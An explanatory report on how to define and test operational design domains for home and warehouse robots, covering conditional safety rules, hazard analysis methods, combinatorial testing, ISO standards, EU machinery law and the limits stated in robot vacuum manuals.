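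The UWE team avoided the problem by breaking the robot waiter's task down by hand. The top-level task, delivering an ordered drink, consists of waiting and looking out for a customer, taking the order, fetching the drink, delivering it and asking whether everything is satisfactory. The team also considered what the robot should do if the bar had run out of the drink or the customer had left. Because people fixed the steps beforehand, the task's name refers to a known set of steps. A learned policy told to clean the kitchen may generate its own steps, and different ones when the kitchen looks different, so passing a "clean the kitchen" test is evidence only about the steps it took that day.

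A list of named tasks is still useful because buyers understand it. It may also be enough for a workplace where one robot does four jobs, provided somebody has written out the steps of each job.

For a robot that takes new instructions, a list of skills and the objects permitted for each sets tighter limits. The domain might allow wiping, but only with water or the detergent supplied, and only on surfaces below 40 °C. It might allow the robot to pick up mugs and plates but not knives. If asked to clean the kitchen, the robot would do only what these permissions allow, and it would have to tell its owner that it had left the knives in the sink. The maker can test each skill across its range of objects. New requests cause fewer problems because most reuse existing skills.

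The weak point of this approach is combinations of skills. A robot may be allowed to carry a jug of water and to put things on the shelf above the toaster, but doing one after the other could start a fire. The lamp cord caught on the pitcher was the same kind of problem.

A domain can instead list outcomes the robot must never cause, such as mixed cleaning products, a hob left on in an empty kitchen or a heavy object placed where it can fall on someone. These rules apply to any task, including ones nobody thought of, but a robot that did nothing would satisfy most of them. They are also hard to enforce, because the robot has to predict the result of an action before taking it.

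Woodman and colleagues built a related system, in which a separate safety layer can override the robot's controller. In simulation, they had the controller command the robot to drive forward while it was at a table, and the safety layer blocked the command. They concede that this was expected, since the rule always applies once the robot has detected a table. The test supports the claim that a rule can hold whatever the controller commands. It is not evidence that anyone can write enough rules, or that a robot would detect a glass table.

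For homes, it seems sensible to permit a robot to use the skills on a list, except where using one would cause a prohibited outcome. The packaging can name the tasks.

### The robot's own state and history

The domain also has to include facts about the robot itself, such as what it has just handled. A car is much the same after driving through a puddle, but a robot that has just handled raw chicken should not touch the salad, even if the kitchen, the people and the salad all fall within its domain.

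What it is holding is the most immediate. A rule from Woodman and colleagues makes the robot slow down if it is carrying something and a person is present. Neither fact alone triggers that rule. The software also needs a threshold for how sure it must be about the person, which they calculate from the severity of the hazard, s, and the risks to humans, movable objects and fixed objects, r_h, r_m and r_f:

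threshold to permit movement = s × max(r_h, r_m, r_f)

threshold to restrict movement = 1 − s × max(r_h, r_m, r_f).

For this rule, the team gives severity a weight of 1.5 and the risk to one person a weight of 0.5, for a product of 0.75. The robot must so slow down once it is 25% confident that somebody is there, whereas a rule permitting movement would require 75% confidence. This asymmetry is sensible, but the weights come from the team's judgement of a small set of hazards, and the team expected to revise them.

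The load also changes how the robot moves, and Prather and Keller grade robots by how they compensate for it. At Levels 1 and 2 the robot relies on load figures that someone entered beforehand, while at Levels 3 and 4 it measures the load. For a robot at Level 1 or 2, the domain should list the specific objects it may carry, since a range of masses would include objects whose weight nobody has entered.

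The domain should also cover actions the robot has started but not finished. A running tap or a lit hob is safe enough while the robot stands beside it. If the owner calls it upstairs, the new task may be harmless, but leaving would let the sink overflow. A list of unfinished actions, each with the condition that ends it, would let the robot turn off the tap before leaving or refuse to leave.

Contamination is the item here that is hard to measure. An ordinary camera can't detect salmonella, and may not detect paint on a folded cloth, so the robot has to rely partly on a record of what its gripper has touched since its last proper wash. The record also has to include anything the gripper may have contaminated. If the robot handles raw chicken and then opens the fridge, both the fridge handle and the next cup it picks up need entries, and those entries remain after the gripper is washed.

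Woodman and colleagues' software includes a simple form of memory. When the robot detects a person, it sets a flag that other rules can use even if the person drops out of view, and a timer can clear the flag if nobody reappears. Keeping the flag is better than forgetting the person immediately, but the timer has the same weakness as the one for the wet floor. It can run out while a child is still hiding behind the sofa.

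### Interactions outside the task

A visitor might start chatting and lean on the robot while it is unloading the dishwasher, and no task list includes being leaned on. The UWE researchers call such events non-mission interactions, meaning interactions with the surroundings that are not part of the robot's job, and suggest they may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to handle.

Dogramadzi and colleagues came to this after an established technique called SHARD fell short. SHARD uses guide words such as "omission", "early" and "late" to prompt engineers to ask how each function might fail. Over six sessions applying it to the robot waiter, the team found that it worked well for faults inside the robot, such as a gripper that lets a cup slip. But they kept returning to the room, because they couldn't judge how bad a failure was without knowing what the robot might run into. A robot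 that crosses the room too fast will knock over a chair if it hits one, but hitting a child could be far worse, and the guide words didn't prompt the team to consider a child. They warn that such tidy sets of prompts may mislead manufacturers into believing their analysis is complete.

They found the same gap in earlier work. The published hazard analysis of the RobuWalker, a robot that helps people stand up and walk, covered its normal operation but not the other things that might be in the room. They also noted that researchers were testing personal robots only in mock homes, with most of the real hazards removed.

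In Harper's summary of their alternative, environmental survey hazard analysis, the analyst first looks for every feature of the surroundings that might require an interaction, intended or not. The analyst then works out what the robot must do about each feature, either to do its job or to survive, and identifies the harm that could result and the design features that would prevent it. The prompts include surfaces, light and noise, obstacles, things that move without purpose, people, animals and other machines. They also cover whether an object appears to the sensors as a point, a line, a surface or a volume, and the line prompt might lead an analyst to consider phone cables.

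For the leaning visitor, the feature is a person standing within reach, and the robot has to bear some of her weight without tipping. She could fall if it drives off, so it needs a way to sense the load and a rule for what to do next. Woodman and colleagues included such rules in an earlier design for a robot that sorts parts. Of its 22 safety rules, seven came from their checklist of surroundings and users. One stops every motor after an unexpected change in weight, and another does so after an unintended movement. A person leaning or pushing could cause either. Stopping works well for a robot on wheels, which then becomes something solid to lean on. A robot on two legs may fall if it simply locks its joints, which is one reason Prather and Keller grade emergency-stop behaviour separately.

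The domain needs an entry for the forces that people apply to the robot, giving each force in newtons and the height at which it acts. A warning in the manual not to lean on the robot can't replace this entry, because a visitor won't have read the manual and leaning on furniture-sized objects is highly foreseeable misuse.

None of this guarantees a complete list. Woodman and colleagues acknowledge this about their own checklist, giving the example of a person whose clothes are wet from the rain, a hazard that none of the systematic methods they examined would have found. Harper and Caleb-Solly report further work on the survey method in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, but the result will still depend on who carries it out. The University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards* advises that the analyst's experience significantly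 affects the result, and that studying only the technology and its main task gives quite a different picture from also studying the setting and secondary tasks. An engineer who has only watched the robot unload dishwashers may never think of the visitor, while a care worker might ask about her straight away.

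## How can the domain be written so that it can be checked?

Shakeri's set definition of a road domain also works for a robot:

domain = { s : c₁(s) ∧ c₂(s) ∧ … ∧ cₘ(s) }

Each c is a condition. A situation, s, gives a value at one moment to every attribute, such as the kind of floor, the light in lux, how full the mug is, and how far away the nearest child is. A robot also needs an attribute for the skill it is using, so that carrying and wiping can have different limits.

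### Why separate ranges are not enough

The simplest conditions limit one attribute at a time. Suppose a maker's tests show that a robot can safely carry a full cup at 0.6 metres a second in an empty room, and an empty cup at the same speed with a child nearby. With a full cup and a child nearby, it is safe only up to 0.2 metres a second. Separate ranges can't express this, because if full cups, nearby children and 0.6 metres a second are each permitted, so are all three together. The maker could ban full cups, ban children or limit the robot to 0.2 metres a second all day, but each option rules out situations the robot handles well. A conditional rule removes only the dangerous ones:

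(cup full ∧ child near) → speed ≤ 0.2 m/s

Like the lower speed limit for cars in rain, this rule needs only "not" and "and", so Shakeri's grammar can express it, although the paper leaves conditional statements to future work. If a child comes in while the robot is moving at 0.6 metres a second, the robot breaks the rule immediately because it can't slow down instantly. A usable rule has to give the robot perhaps half a second to slow down, but Shakeri's statements describe only single moments.

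Software can already check rules of this kind for cars. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates a domain from a readable text format into logic for a solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together. The example domain, for a parking assistant, requires a curved parking area more than 12 metres long and excludes puddles or snow when the area is on the hard shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. The solver rejects a snow-covered, 13-metre area on the hard shoulder, even though it is curved and long enough.

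The tool can also check whether any situation could satisfy a domain. This would catch the contradiction in requiring a robot to stay a metre from everyone and also hand people their cups, provided the maker checks each skill separately. The domain as a whole would pass, because a robot mopping an empty room would satisfy both conditions. The solver can't determine whether 0.2 metres a second is the right limit.

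The writer also has to decide how to treat anything the domain doesn't mention. OpenODD 1.0.0, which ASAM (2025) released in April 2025, has a permissive mode and a restrictive mode. The restrictive mode excludes anything not specified. According to Felske and colleagues, writers can set the mode for the whole domain or for each attribute. The restrictive mode is safer for a robot, but it mainly helps with attributes somebody has listed. If the list of items is "plates, cups, cutlery", a candle is excluded. But if nobody has listed smoke as an attribute, there is no value to exclude. A robot that refused to work whenever a situation had an unlisted property would never work, because every situation has one.

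### The York method

The conditions used in this logic still have to be found. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for finding them, and calls the domain an "operational domain model". The procedure's first stage has four activities, illustrated here with an invented kitchen robot that has wheels and one arm.

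Activity 1 is to state what the robot does by itself. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load its packages safely. The kitchen robot clears the table after a meal and loads the dishwasher. It puts any cup containing liquid beside the sink for a person to empty, and it doesn't add detergent or start the machine.

Activity 2 is to define the domain model and validate it by checking that its scope and level of detail are right and recording the results. The level of detail is difficult to choose. "Wall" is too coarse for the office robot because a laser sensor may miss a translucent one, and "people" is too coarse for a shuttle bus among pedestrians because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. "Cup" may be too coarse in a kitchen because a depth camera can have trouble with clear glass. But each added distinction multiplies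 the combinations to analyze, and too many make the analysis intractable.

Activity 3 is to define and validate the operating scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, or snapshots, linked by actions and events, such as the office robot and a member of staff approaching the same corner from opposite directions. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for a complex, open environment. They recommend looking for missing ones through simulations, records from systems in use, and reviews by people with varied experience. A missed scenario inside the domain is dangerous because the maker has vouched for the robot there without assessing that scenario.

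In Activity 4, the maker assembles the results into an argument that the model includes everything that could affect safety, in enough detail, and that the relevant scenarios are complete and correct. The maker also argues that the robot can do its job safely in the *entire* domain. This is hard to defend because the domain includes situations where every attribute is at its worst permitted value at once. Conditional rules make it easier by removing some of those situations.

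The next stage of the method helps find such rules. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For example, the robot is carrying a cup to the sink, the cup is full and a child is near, and the robot keeps its speed. The analyst considers what is really there, what the robot's software has registered, and each decision the robot could take. In their table for a robot that meets an object, continuing at full speed ends in a collision whether or not the software has registered the object. A speed limit addresses the case where the robot registers the full cup and the child but keeps its speed. It does not help if the software has registered the cup as empty, so the maker also needs a reliable way to measure the liquid.

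After some faults, a robot or vehicle should operate in a smaller domain, which Hawkins and colleagues call a reduced operating domain. Their example is a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed. If the kitchen robot's temperature sensor failed, the maker could have it treat every cup as hot and keep working only when no child or pet was near. Or the maker could keep the same domain and stop the robot from handling cups.

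### A domain for clearing the table

Here is the kitchen robot's domain, with invented limits. Each attribute has three permitted bands and one that is always outside.

| Attribute | Permitted bands | Outside | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on the route | Hard; short carpet; door strip up to 10 mm | Wet, or loose rug | Depth camera, wheel slip |
| Spare width at narrowest gap | Over 300 mm; 150–300; 80–150 | Under 80 mm | Laser scanner |
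| Light at the table | Over 500 lux; 200–500; 100–200 | Under 100 lux | Light sensor |
| Item | Plate or bowl; cup; blunt cutlery | Anything else | Camera |
| Mass of item | Under 0.3 kg; 0.3–0.7; 0.7–1.5 | Over 1.5 kg | Force sensor in wrist |
| Liquid in item | None; up to half full; over half | Within 1 cm of the rim | Camera, wrist sensor |
| Surface temperature | Under 30 °C; 30–45; 45–60 | Over 60 °C | Infrared sensor |
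| Objects to move first | None; one; two | Three or more | Depth camera |
| Nearest child or pet | None in room; over 3 m; 1–3 m | Under 1 m | Cameras, laser scanner |
| Nearest adult | None in room; over 1 m; 0.5–1 m | Under 0.5 m | Cameras, laser scanner |
| Speed while carrying | Up to 0.2 m/s; 0.2–0.4; 0.4–0.6 | Over 0.6 m/s | Wheel and joint encoders |
| Dishwasher | Empty; dirty, upper rack free; dirty, lower rack free | Clean, full or unknown | Camera, signal from machine |

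Four conditional rules apply as well:

- If the item is over half full and a child or pet is within 3 metres, the speed limit is 0.2 m/s.
- If the item's surface is above 45 °C, no child or pet may be within 3 metres.
- If the light is below 200 lux, the speed limit is 0.4 m/s.
- If the spare width is below 150 mm, the speed limit is 0.2 m/s.

Twelve attributes with four bands each give 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations. The ranges alone allow 3¹² = 531,441 of them, and the four rules cut that by about 40%, to 317,844. Some of these make no sense, such as a fork that is more than half full.

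A warehouse robot that moves totes (standard plastic crates) needs a much shorter list. The limits here are also invented, and any condition that falls in neither of the two bands is outside the domain.

| Attribute | Permitted bands | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Level dry concrete; dry ramp up to 3° | Site survey, tilt sensor |
| Tote | Small standard; large standard | Barcode |
| Load | Up to 8 kg; 8–15 kg | Scale at loading station |
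| Aisle width | Over 1.8 m; 1.2–1.8 m | Site map, laser scanner |
| Nearest trained worker | Over 4 m; 2–4 m | Laser scanner |
| Speed | Up to 0.5 m/s; 0.5–1.5 m/s | Wheel encoders |

The robot must stay at or below 0.5 metres a second if a worker is within 4 metres, or if it is carrying more than 8 kg on a ramp. These limits allow 44 of the 64 combinations. At ten minutes a test, a team could run all 64 in about eleven hours. Testing each of the kitchen robot's 317,844 combinations once would take about six years without a break. The warehouse also does part of the checking by weighing the load, labelling the tote and keeping untrained people out.

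### From conditions to test scenarios

A combination of conditions isn't yet a test, because it doesn't specify what the robot is doing or what counts as success. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* adds both by crossing each driving behaviour b with a choice of domain values ω:

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

Here S is a family of scenarios, and ⊗ means placing the behaviour in those scenarios. Each behaviour is described in five fields, which a robot maker could reuse.

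| Field | Lane change | Carrying a cup (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The route or an obstacle requires another lane | The gripper lifts a cup |
| Entry and exit | Large enough gap; vehicle centred in new lane | Cup upright; cup standing by the sink or in the rack |
| What it must detect | Nearby vehicles, closing times, indicators | Liquid level, people, pets, obstacles |
| Measures | Gap to other vehicles, harsh movements, lane departures | Speed, distance to child, liquid spilled |
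| Effect of conditions | Larger gap needed in rain, fog or darkness | Lower speed in dim light or near a child |

In the paper's worked example, a vehicle changes lanes on a wet three-lane highway at night while another vehicle cuts into the target lane, 1.5 seconds from a collision. To pass the test, the first vehicle must keep a larger gap than it would need in good conditions (20% larger, as an illustrative figure) and settle near the centre of the lane within three seconds of finishing the lane change.

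The kitchen version might have a mug two-thirds full at 40 °C, 150 lux of light and a child walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second. The dim light limits the robot to 0.4 metres a second. To pass, it must slow to 0.2 metres a second by the time the child is 3 metres away, without spilling anything. The two approach each other at up to 1.4 metres a second, so if the robot takes half a second to react and slow down, it must begin responding when the child is about 3.7 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar margin for a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h but uses 12 km/h as its own limit. If the child appears from a doorway 2 metres away, the robot can't slow down before the child is within 3 metres, so the test is whether it slows down within the time allowed.

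Loading a dishwasher is more like docking a lorry at a freight depot than changing lanes. The lorry has to confirm that the bay is free, check for ground crew and line itself up within a tolerance, much as a gripper lines up a plate with a slot. According to the paper, there are almost no published benchmarks for this kind of behaviour, and no known public measure of how completely a set of scenarios covers a specification.

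### What pairwise testing covers

Pairwise testing is a partial measure from software testing, where exhaustive testing is also rarely possible. It means choosing tests so that every pair of values from two different attributes occurs at least once. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, and with four values per attribute, each pair of attributes has 16 combinations, for a total of 66 × 16 = 1,056 pairs of values. A single test covers 66 of these, so at least 16 tests are needed. In practice the number is somewhat higher because some pairs of values occur in more than one test.

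Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) illustrate the method with three two-valued settings, where four tests cover every pair. The same pattern, applied to the cup, gives this:

| Test | Cup | Child | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Near | Slow |
| 2 | Full | Absent | Fast |
| 3 | Empty | Near | Fast |
| 4 | Empty | Absent | Slow |

The four tests cover every pair of conditions, including a full cup at high speed and a child nearby at high speed. But no test combines all three, so a robot that ignores the conditional rule could pass all four. The tests would also miss a three-way hazard that nobody had written a rule for.

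In ordinary software, testing every pair of values catches many failures. In a web server that Kuhn and colleagues examined, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures and two values together caused another 30%. Pairwise testing might miss the remaining 30% or so. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six values for very strong assurance. NIST (2016) reported that no failure then known had involved more than six values.

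For the kitchen robot, covering every combination of three values takes at least 4³ = 64 tests. Covering every combination of four values takes at least 256 tests, and six takes at least 4,096. At ten minutes each, 4,096 tests would take about 28 days of continuous testing, which is feasible for a maker.

The six-value pattern is less certain to hold for learned policies, because NIST's evidence comes from software faults, many of which recur whenever the same values do. A learned policy might drop one mug in fifty under conditions that look identical, so each test needs repeating. It might also fail because of something that isn't an attribute, such as the pattern on a plate. No selection of values from these twelve attributes would produce a test for a tablecloth caught under a plate. Pairwise coverage is a sensible minimum for the kitchen robot, with extra tests for every conditional rule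 and every hazardous scenario the analysts have found.

### Three tests of a good specification

In a good specification, the robot can observe each attribute, the user can understand it, and evidence supports each limit. The road standards give limited help with observation because ISO doesn't cover monitoring requirements or basic test procedures for individual attributes. The maker therefore has to fill in the "checked by" column.

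*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) requires a specification that reviewers can read and approve. Households need an even plainer version, because few owners know what 100 lux looks like, but most can follow "leave the ceiling light on". The plain version should be at least as strict as the formal one, but it can leave out anything the owner can't control, such as the robot's speed.

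Engineers should be able to trace each limit to its evidence. Skoglund and colleagues want every requirement to have an identifier, an owner, a status and a link to its source, with a recorded reason for each change. If the maker replaces the depth camera, engineers can then find every limit that relied on the old one. Writers using their template must also choose left-hand or right-hand traffic, because that attribute has no default. A robot template could likewise require writers to specify whether children may be present. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) instead derives attributes from the causes of possible accidents, gives each attribute a unit and a limit, and links it to the events it affects.

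Evidence can also leave gaps within a range. Hawkins and colleagues mention a medical imaging system that was usable only for patients aged 40–45 and 65–85 because of the available training data. If the kitchen robot's maker had tested it in dim and bright light but not in between, the maker would need separate evidence for medium light before including it in the domain.

### When the robot can't observe an attribute

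The maker has several better options than deleting an attribute that the robot can't observe. On a permissive reading, deleting it widens the claim to every value of that attribute.

A proxy is something the robot can measure in place of the attribute. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that can't measure rainfall directly, so it uses its wipers switching to rapid as a proxy. They accept this because the wipers switch before rainfall reaches the domain's limit, so the car errs on the safe side. Surface temperature is a worse proxy for the heat of a drink. It works for a thin china cup, but a double-walled mug can be cool outside and scalding inside.

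When the value is unknown, the robot can assume the most dangerous one. For example, it could treat any mug with a lid as hot and more than half full, and so stay away from children and pets while carrying it. This makes the robot somewhat less convenient, but the existing rules already cover the case.

Another source can sometimes supply a value that the robot's own sensors can't. Clean and dirty plates may look the same to a camera, but the dishwasher can report that it has finished a cycle and that nobody has opened the door since. The owner can identify the hand-painted bowl that must never go in the dishwasher. This kind of record depends on someone keeping it accurate and complete. A guest who brings her own bowl won't have registered it, so the robot could leave any unregistered bowl on the table.

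If no proxy, safe assumption or outside source is available, the maker has to remove the capability. This robot's cameras may miss a hairline crack that could make a glass break in the gripper, so the maker leaves drinking glasses off its list of items.

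## What limits do standards, laws and makers set today?

ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery — General principles for design* (2010), applies to all kinds of machines. A designer who follows it first sets out the "limits of the machinery", which describe what the machine is for, who will use it, where it will work and how long it will last. The designer then looks for hazards, since identifying them requires knowing these limits. In ordinary machine safety, the limits are the nearest equivalent of an operational design domain.

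| Limits | What the designer sets out | Kitchen robot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Intended use, foreseeable misuse, operating modes, users' abilities and training, other people nearby | Clears tables; somebody may ask it to carry a knife |
| Space | Range of movement, room for people to work on it or beside it | Arm reaches 80 cm |
| Time | Service life, maintenance intervals | New gripper pads every year |
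| Other | Materials it handles, surroundings, cleanliness | Dry floor, at least 100 lux |

Most of this would fit in the kitchen robot's domain from the previous section, but that domain had no entry for time. It let the robot carry up to 1.5 kg, a limit its maker presumably tested with new gripper pads. Rubber hardens with age, so after two years the robot might drop a pan it once held securely. A robot's domain should therefore include the age or wear of any part that a limit depends on.

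The limits of the machinery guide risk assessment during design, but ISO 12100 doesn't require the machine to check that it is operating within them. For example, a bandsaw meant for dry indoor use will still start outdoors in the rain.

### Why a warning comes last

ISO 12100 also ranks the ways to reduce risk. Designers should first change the design itself, then add guards or other protective devices, and only then rely on "information for use", which means manuals, labels and warnings.

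ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of an older standard for personal care robots, follows the same order. Its clauses on environmental conditions and on autonomous decisions and actions each start with safe design, then cover safeguards, information for use, and verification and validation. If a robot slips on wet tiles, for example, its maker should first look for wheels that grip, then for a sensor that stops the robot at the edge of a puddle, and then address any remaining risk by writing "dry floors only" in the manual.

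By this ranking, a domain described only in the manual is the weakest kind of protection. It becomes a safeguard if the robot itself checks whether it is within the domain and stops in time.

The draft also has requirements for sensing objects and the travel surface, and for limiting where a robot operates. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits. The manufacturer of a robot that helps people out of chairs therefore has to decide which kinds of contact to permit.

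Some of the numbers behind such limits are less reliable than they look. Woodman and colleagues, for example, based their distance rule on ISO 13855. In a footnote to the draft, ISO tells anyone using that standard to consider whether its figures suit the robot's intended users, especially children and elderly people.

### Standards that sort robots by place

The published standard closest to a home robot is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people, whatever the age or ability of the intended user. It addresses hazards that arise when people install and maintain the robot properly and use it as intended, or in reasonably foreseeable conditions. A wet floor and a visiting toddler are easy to foresee in most homes, so a maker can't remove them from the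 standard's scope just by leaving them out of the manual.

When ISO published that edition, it warned that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on how hard a robot could hit someone before causing pain or injury. A maker that followed the standard could still have to find its own evidence for a limit on contact force.

The revision of ISO 13482 drops robots that carry people and covers professional service robots as well as personal ones. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in mid-June 2026. In *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, the testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", but the webinar's title doesn't prove that ISO has published the standard.

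Under the 2024 draft, the standard applies to a robot with several intended uses, such as a general-purpose robot, if at least one of those uses falls within the standard's scope. A maker couldn't avoid it by adding factory work to a home robot's intended uses.

The draft's scope is narrower in other respects. The 2014 scope included pets and property where appropriate, whereas the draft is limited primarily to human safety. The draft also leaves cleaning robots to separate appliance standards, so a robot vacuum and a humanoid pushing an ordinary vacuum cleaner could vacuum the same living room under different standards.

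Separate documents cover factories. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is a draft standard for legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO started it because no existing standard fitted these robots. ISO explained in its proposal that its driverless truck standard excluded them, its industrial robot standard didn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 didn't address industrial environments.

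Another draft, ISO 25874, is a general standard that sets out safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. Under the 2024 draft, a standard for one type of machine takes precedence over a general one wherever they differ.

| Document | Robots and places | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, for users of any age or ability | Published; ISO plans to replace it |
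| Revision of ISO 13482 | Personal and professional service robots outside industry and medicine | Final draft, mid-June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial environments | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

The last two drafts share the definition of an industrial environment mentioned earlier, which depends on whether the public can freely enter a workplace. In a care home, the staff-only kitchen seems to qualify as industrial, but the dining room next door doesn't. A two-legged robot carrying plates from the kitchen to the dining room would therefore move from the scope of one standard to that of another.

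Taken literally, the definition would cover a private house with a paid cleaner, since the house is the cleaner's workplace and the public can't walk in. ISO clearly doesn't intend this, because it gives household robots as an example of non-industrial use.

The draft of ISO 25785-1 also excludes certain conditions, including freezers, strong magnetic fields, explosive atmospheres, and loads such as molten metal or acid. These exclusions roughly define the standard's own domain, so the maker of a humanoid for a frozen-food warehouse would need other grounds for calling the robot safe. The draft also doesn't cover hazards related to specific hygiene requirements, so it is an incomplete guide for the care home's kitchen.

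The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, for example by remote control. It would not cover a humanoid that a worker steered around a warehouse with a headset, though it apparently would if software did part of the steering.

### Assessing the robot or the job

Standards bodies also differ over what to assess. According to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, and R15.06, the American version, now refer to a "collaborative application" instead of a "collaborative robot". The assessment covers a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular workspace with people around it. If a company moves the robot or gives it another job, somebody has to assess the risks again.

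This is close to assessing a robot within a domain. In a factory, the assessor is usually the integrator, the firm that sets up the robot for the customer. A household has no integrator, and an owner isn't going to commission a risk assessment for each new chore.

On 28 February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. According to Robot Today, the system grades a robot's intelligence from Lv1 to Lv5, and the grade is the same wherever the robot is used. The article compares these grades with SAE's levels of driving automation. But a Level 4 car also has a stated operational design domain, and without one, a buyer would learn little from a robot's grade about where it could work safely.

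The article's contrast between certifying the robot in China and certifying the job in North America is probably too simple. One of the six parts of the Chinese system covers particular settings, including factories, health care, elder care and household service. According to Robot Today, this part concerns how well the robot completes its tasks in each setting. That could produce useful evidence about a home, but a robot can complete a task unsafely, for example by carrying a knife past a child while loading the dishwasher.

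A separate Chinese proposal would tie a rule to a kind of place. 24 Chasa's *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article, reports that the ministry is seeking public comment on a draft of a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Its rules on personal data include automatic protections in private spaces. The standard would also require users to give explicit consent before any intimate physical contact with a robot. To apply the private-space protections, a robot would need some way to recognise that it had entered a room such as a bedroom.

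In North America, Intertek names UL 3300 as a requirement for service robots. The standard's title, at least, classifies the robots it covers by role: service, communication, information, education and entertainment.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) makes some of these ideas legal duties. It requires the manufacturer to determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards and reduce the risks. As corrected in 2023, the regulation was due to apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive.

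The manufacturer's instructions must describe the intended use and warn against misuse that experience has shown might occur. Experience with humanoids in homes is still limited, but the manufacturer must also consider misuse it could reasonably foresee. For example, if it is easy to predict that a child will try to ride on the robot's back, the manufacturer must address that risk before an accident happens.

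The Regulation adds duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The risk assessment must cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of that behaviour. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must also allow data about its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

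The phrase "defined task and movement space" comes close to requiring an operational design domain, but on its own it doesn't specify how precise the definition must be. It is easy to apply to a warehouse robot that moves totes between two marked areas. The maker of a home robot, however, could define the task as "household chores" and the space as "the home", and the rule would then exclude very little. If the maker instead defined the task as clearing plates, cups and blunt cutlery, carrying a knife would break the rule.

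It is also unclear which learned policies count as self-evolving. A policy that keeps learning inside the home presumably does. But many makers train a policy on their own computers and send it to robots as an update. The policy then stays the same until the maker changes it, so the maker could argue that the robot isn't self-evolving.

The Regulation may not cover home robots at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a humanoid with Wi-Fi that washes dishes might count as one. ISO may expect the Regulation to cover home robots, because its draft revision of ISO 13482 includes an annex that relates the standard to the Regulation's essential requirements. However, the draft also covers professional robots, which could be the only reason for the annex.

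### The fine print on a robot vacuum

Robot vacuums have been in homes for more than twenty years, and their manuals contain something like an operational design domain. In the manual for one model, Philips (2021) allows only indoor use and prohibits use in hazardous areas, such as those close to fireplaces, showers and swimming pools. It also warns that the robot may clean soft floors less well than hard ones. A home robot's domain should separate safety limits like the first two from performance warnings like the last, because an owner may reasonably accept poor cleaning but not a dangerous accident.

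Philips lets children aged eight and over use the robot if they have had supervision or instruction and understand the hazards. It tells owners to keep the robot and its cord out of reach of younger children. Because the robot drives around on the floor, where babies crawl, the only sure way to follow that instruction is to keep small children out of the room.

*Safety Information*, the leaflet for another home floor-cleaning robot, has nearly the same rule about children aged eight. The shared wording suggests that makers probably took the age limit from general rules for appliances rather than from testing how seven-year-olds behave around each robot. The leaflet also prohibits outdoor, commercial and industrial use, so using the robot in a small office would be outside its stated limits even if the floor were the same as in a home.

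The manual for the *Kbs W3* floor robot gives a temperature range of 0 to 45 °C and prohibits use on liquids or sticky substances. It also prohibits use in "suspended environments", which include stairs, open balconies, the tops of furniture and duplex apartments. The writer presumably meant the open edge of an upper floor, but taken literally, the manual excludes all duplexes. A more precise attribute, such as an unguarded drop of more than a few centimetres, would avoid this mistake.

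Before each use, owners of this robot have to tidy away cables and remove sharp objects such as glass and nails. The maker therefore relies on the household to meet some of the conditions in the robot's operational design domain. This can work when the robot runs for an hour while somebody is at home. It is less reliable when the owner leaves for work at 8 a.m. with the robot scheduled for 11 a.m., because a cat could pull a charging cable onto the floor in between.

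A workplace can do more of this preparation. SoftBank Robotics tells users of a commercial floor cleaner to put out the usual cleaning signs when it runs by itself, and to keep children and pets from touching it because the machine could pull them underneath. Staff in a shopping centre can put out the signs and watch the machine, but signs are less useful in a home with a toddler who can't read them.

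AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has instructions for one of its robots that come closer to a domain for a general-purpose machine. It tells users to run the robot on flat ground, away from steep slopes, large drops, fragile surfaces and vibration, and to avoid humidity, extreme temperatures, and cramped or crowded places. Almost all of these conditions could be domain attributes, but the instructions give no figures for them. People might disagree about whether a five-degree ramp is steep. A robot with a tilt sensor could measure the ramp, but it could judge whether the ramp was too steep only if the maker had set a limit.

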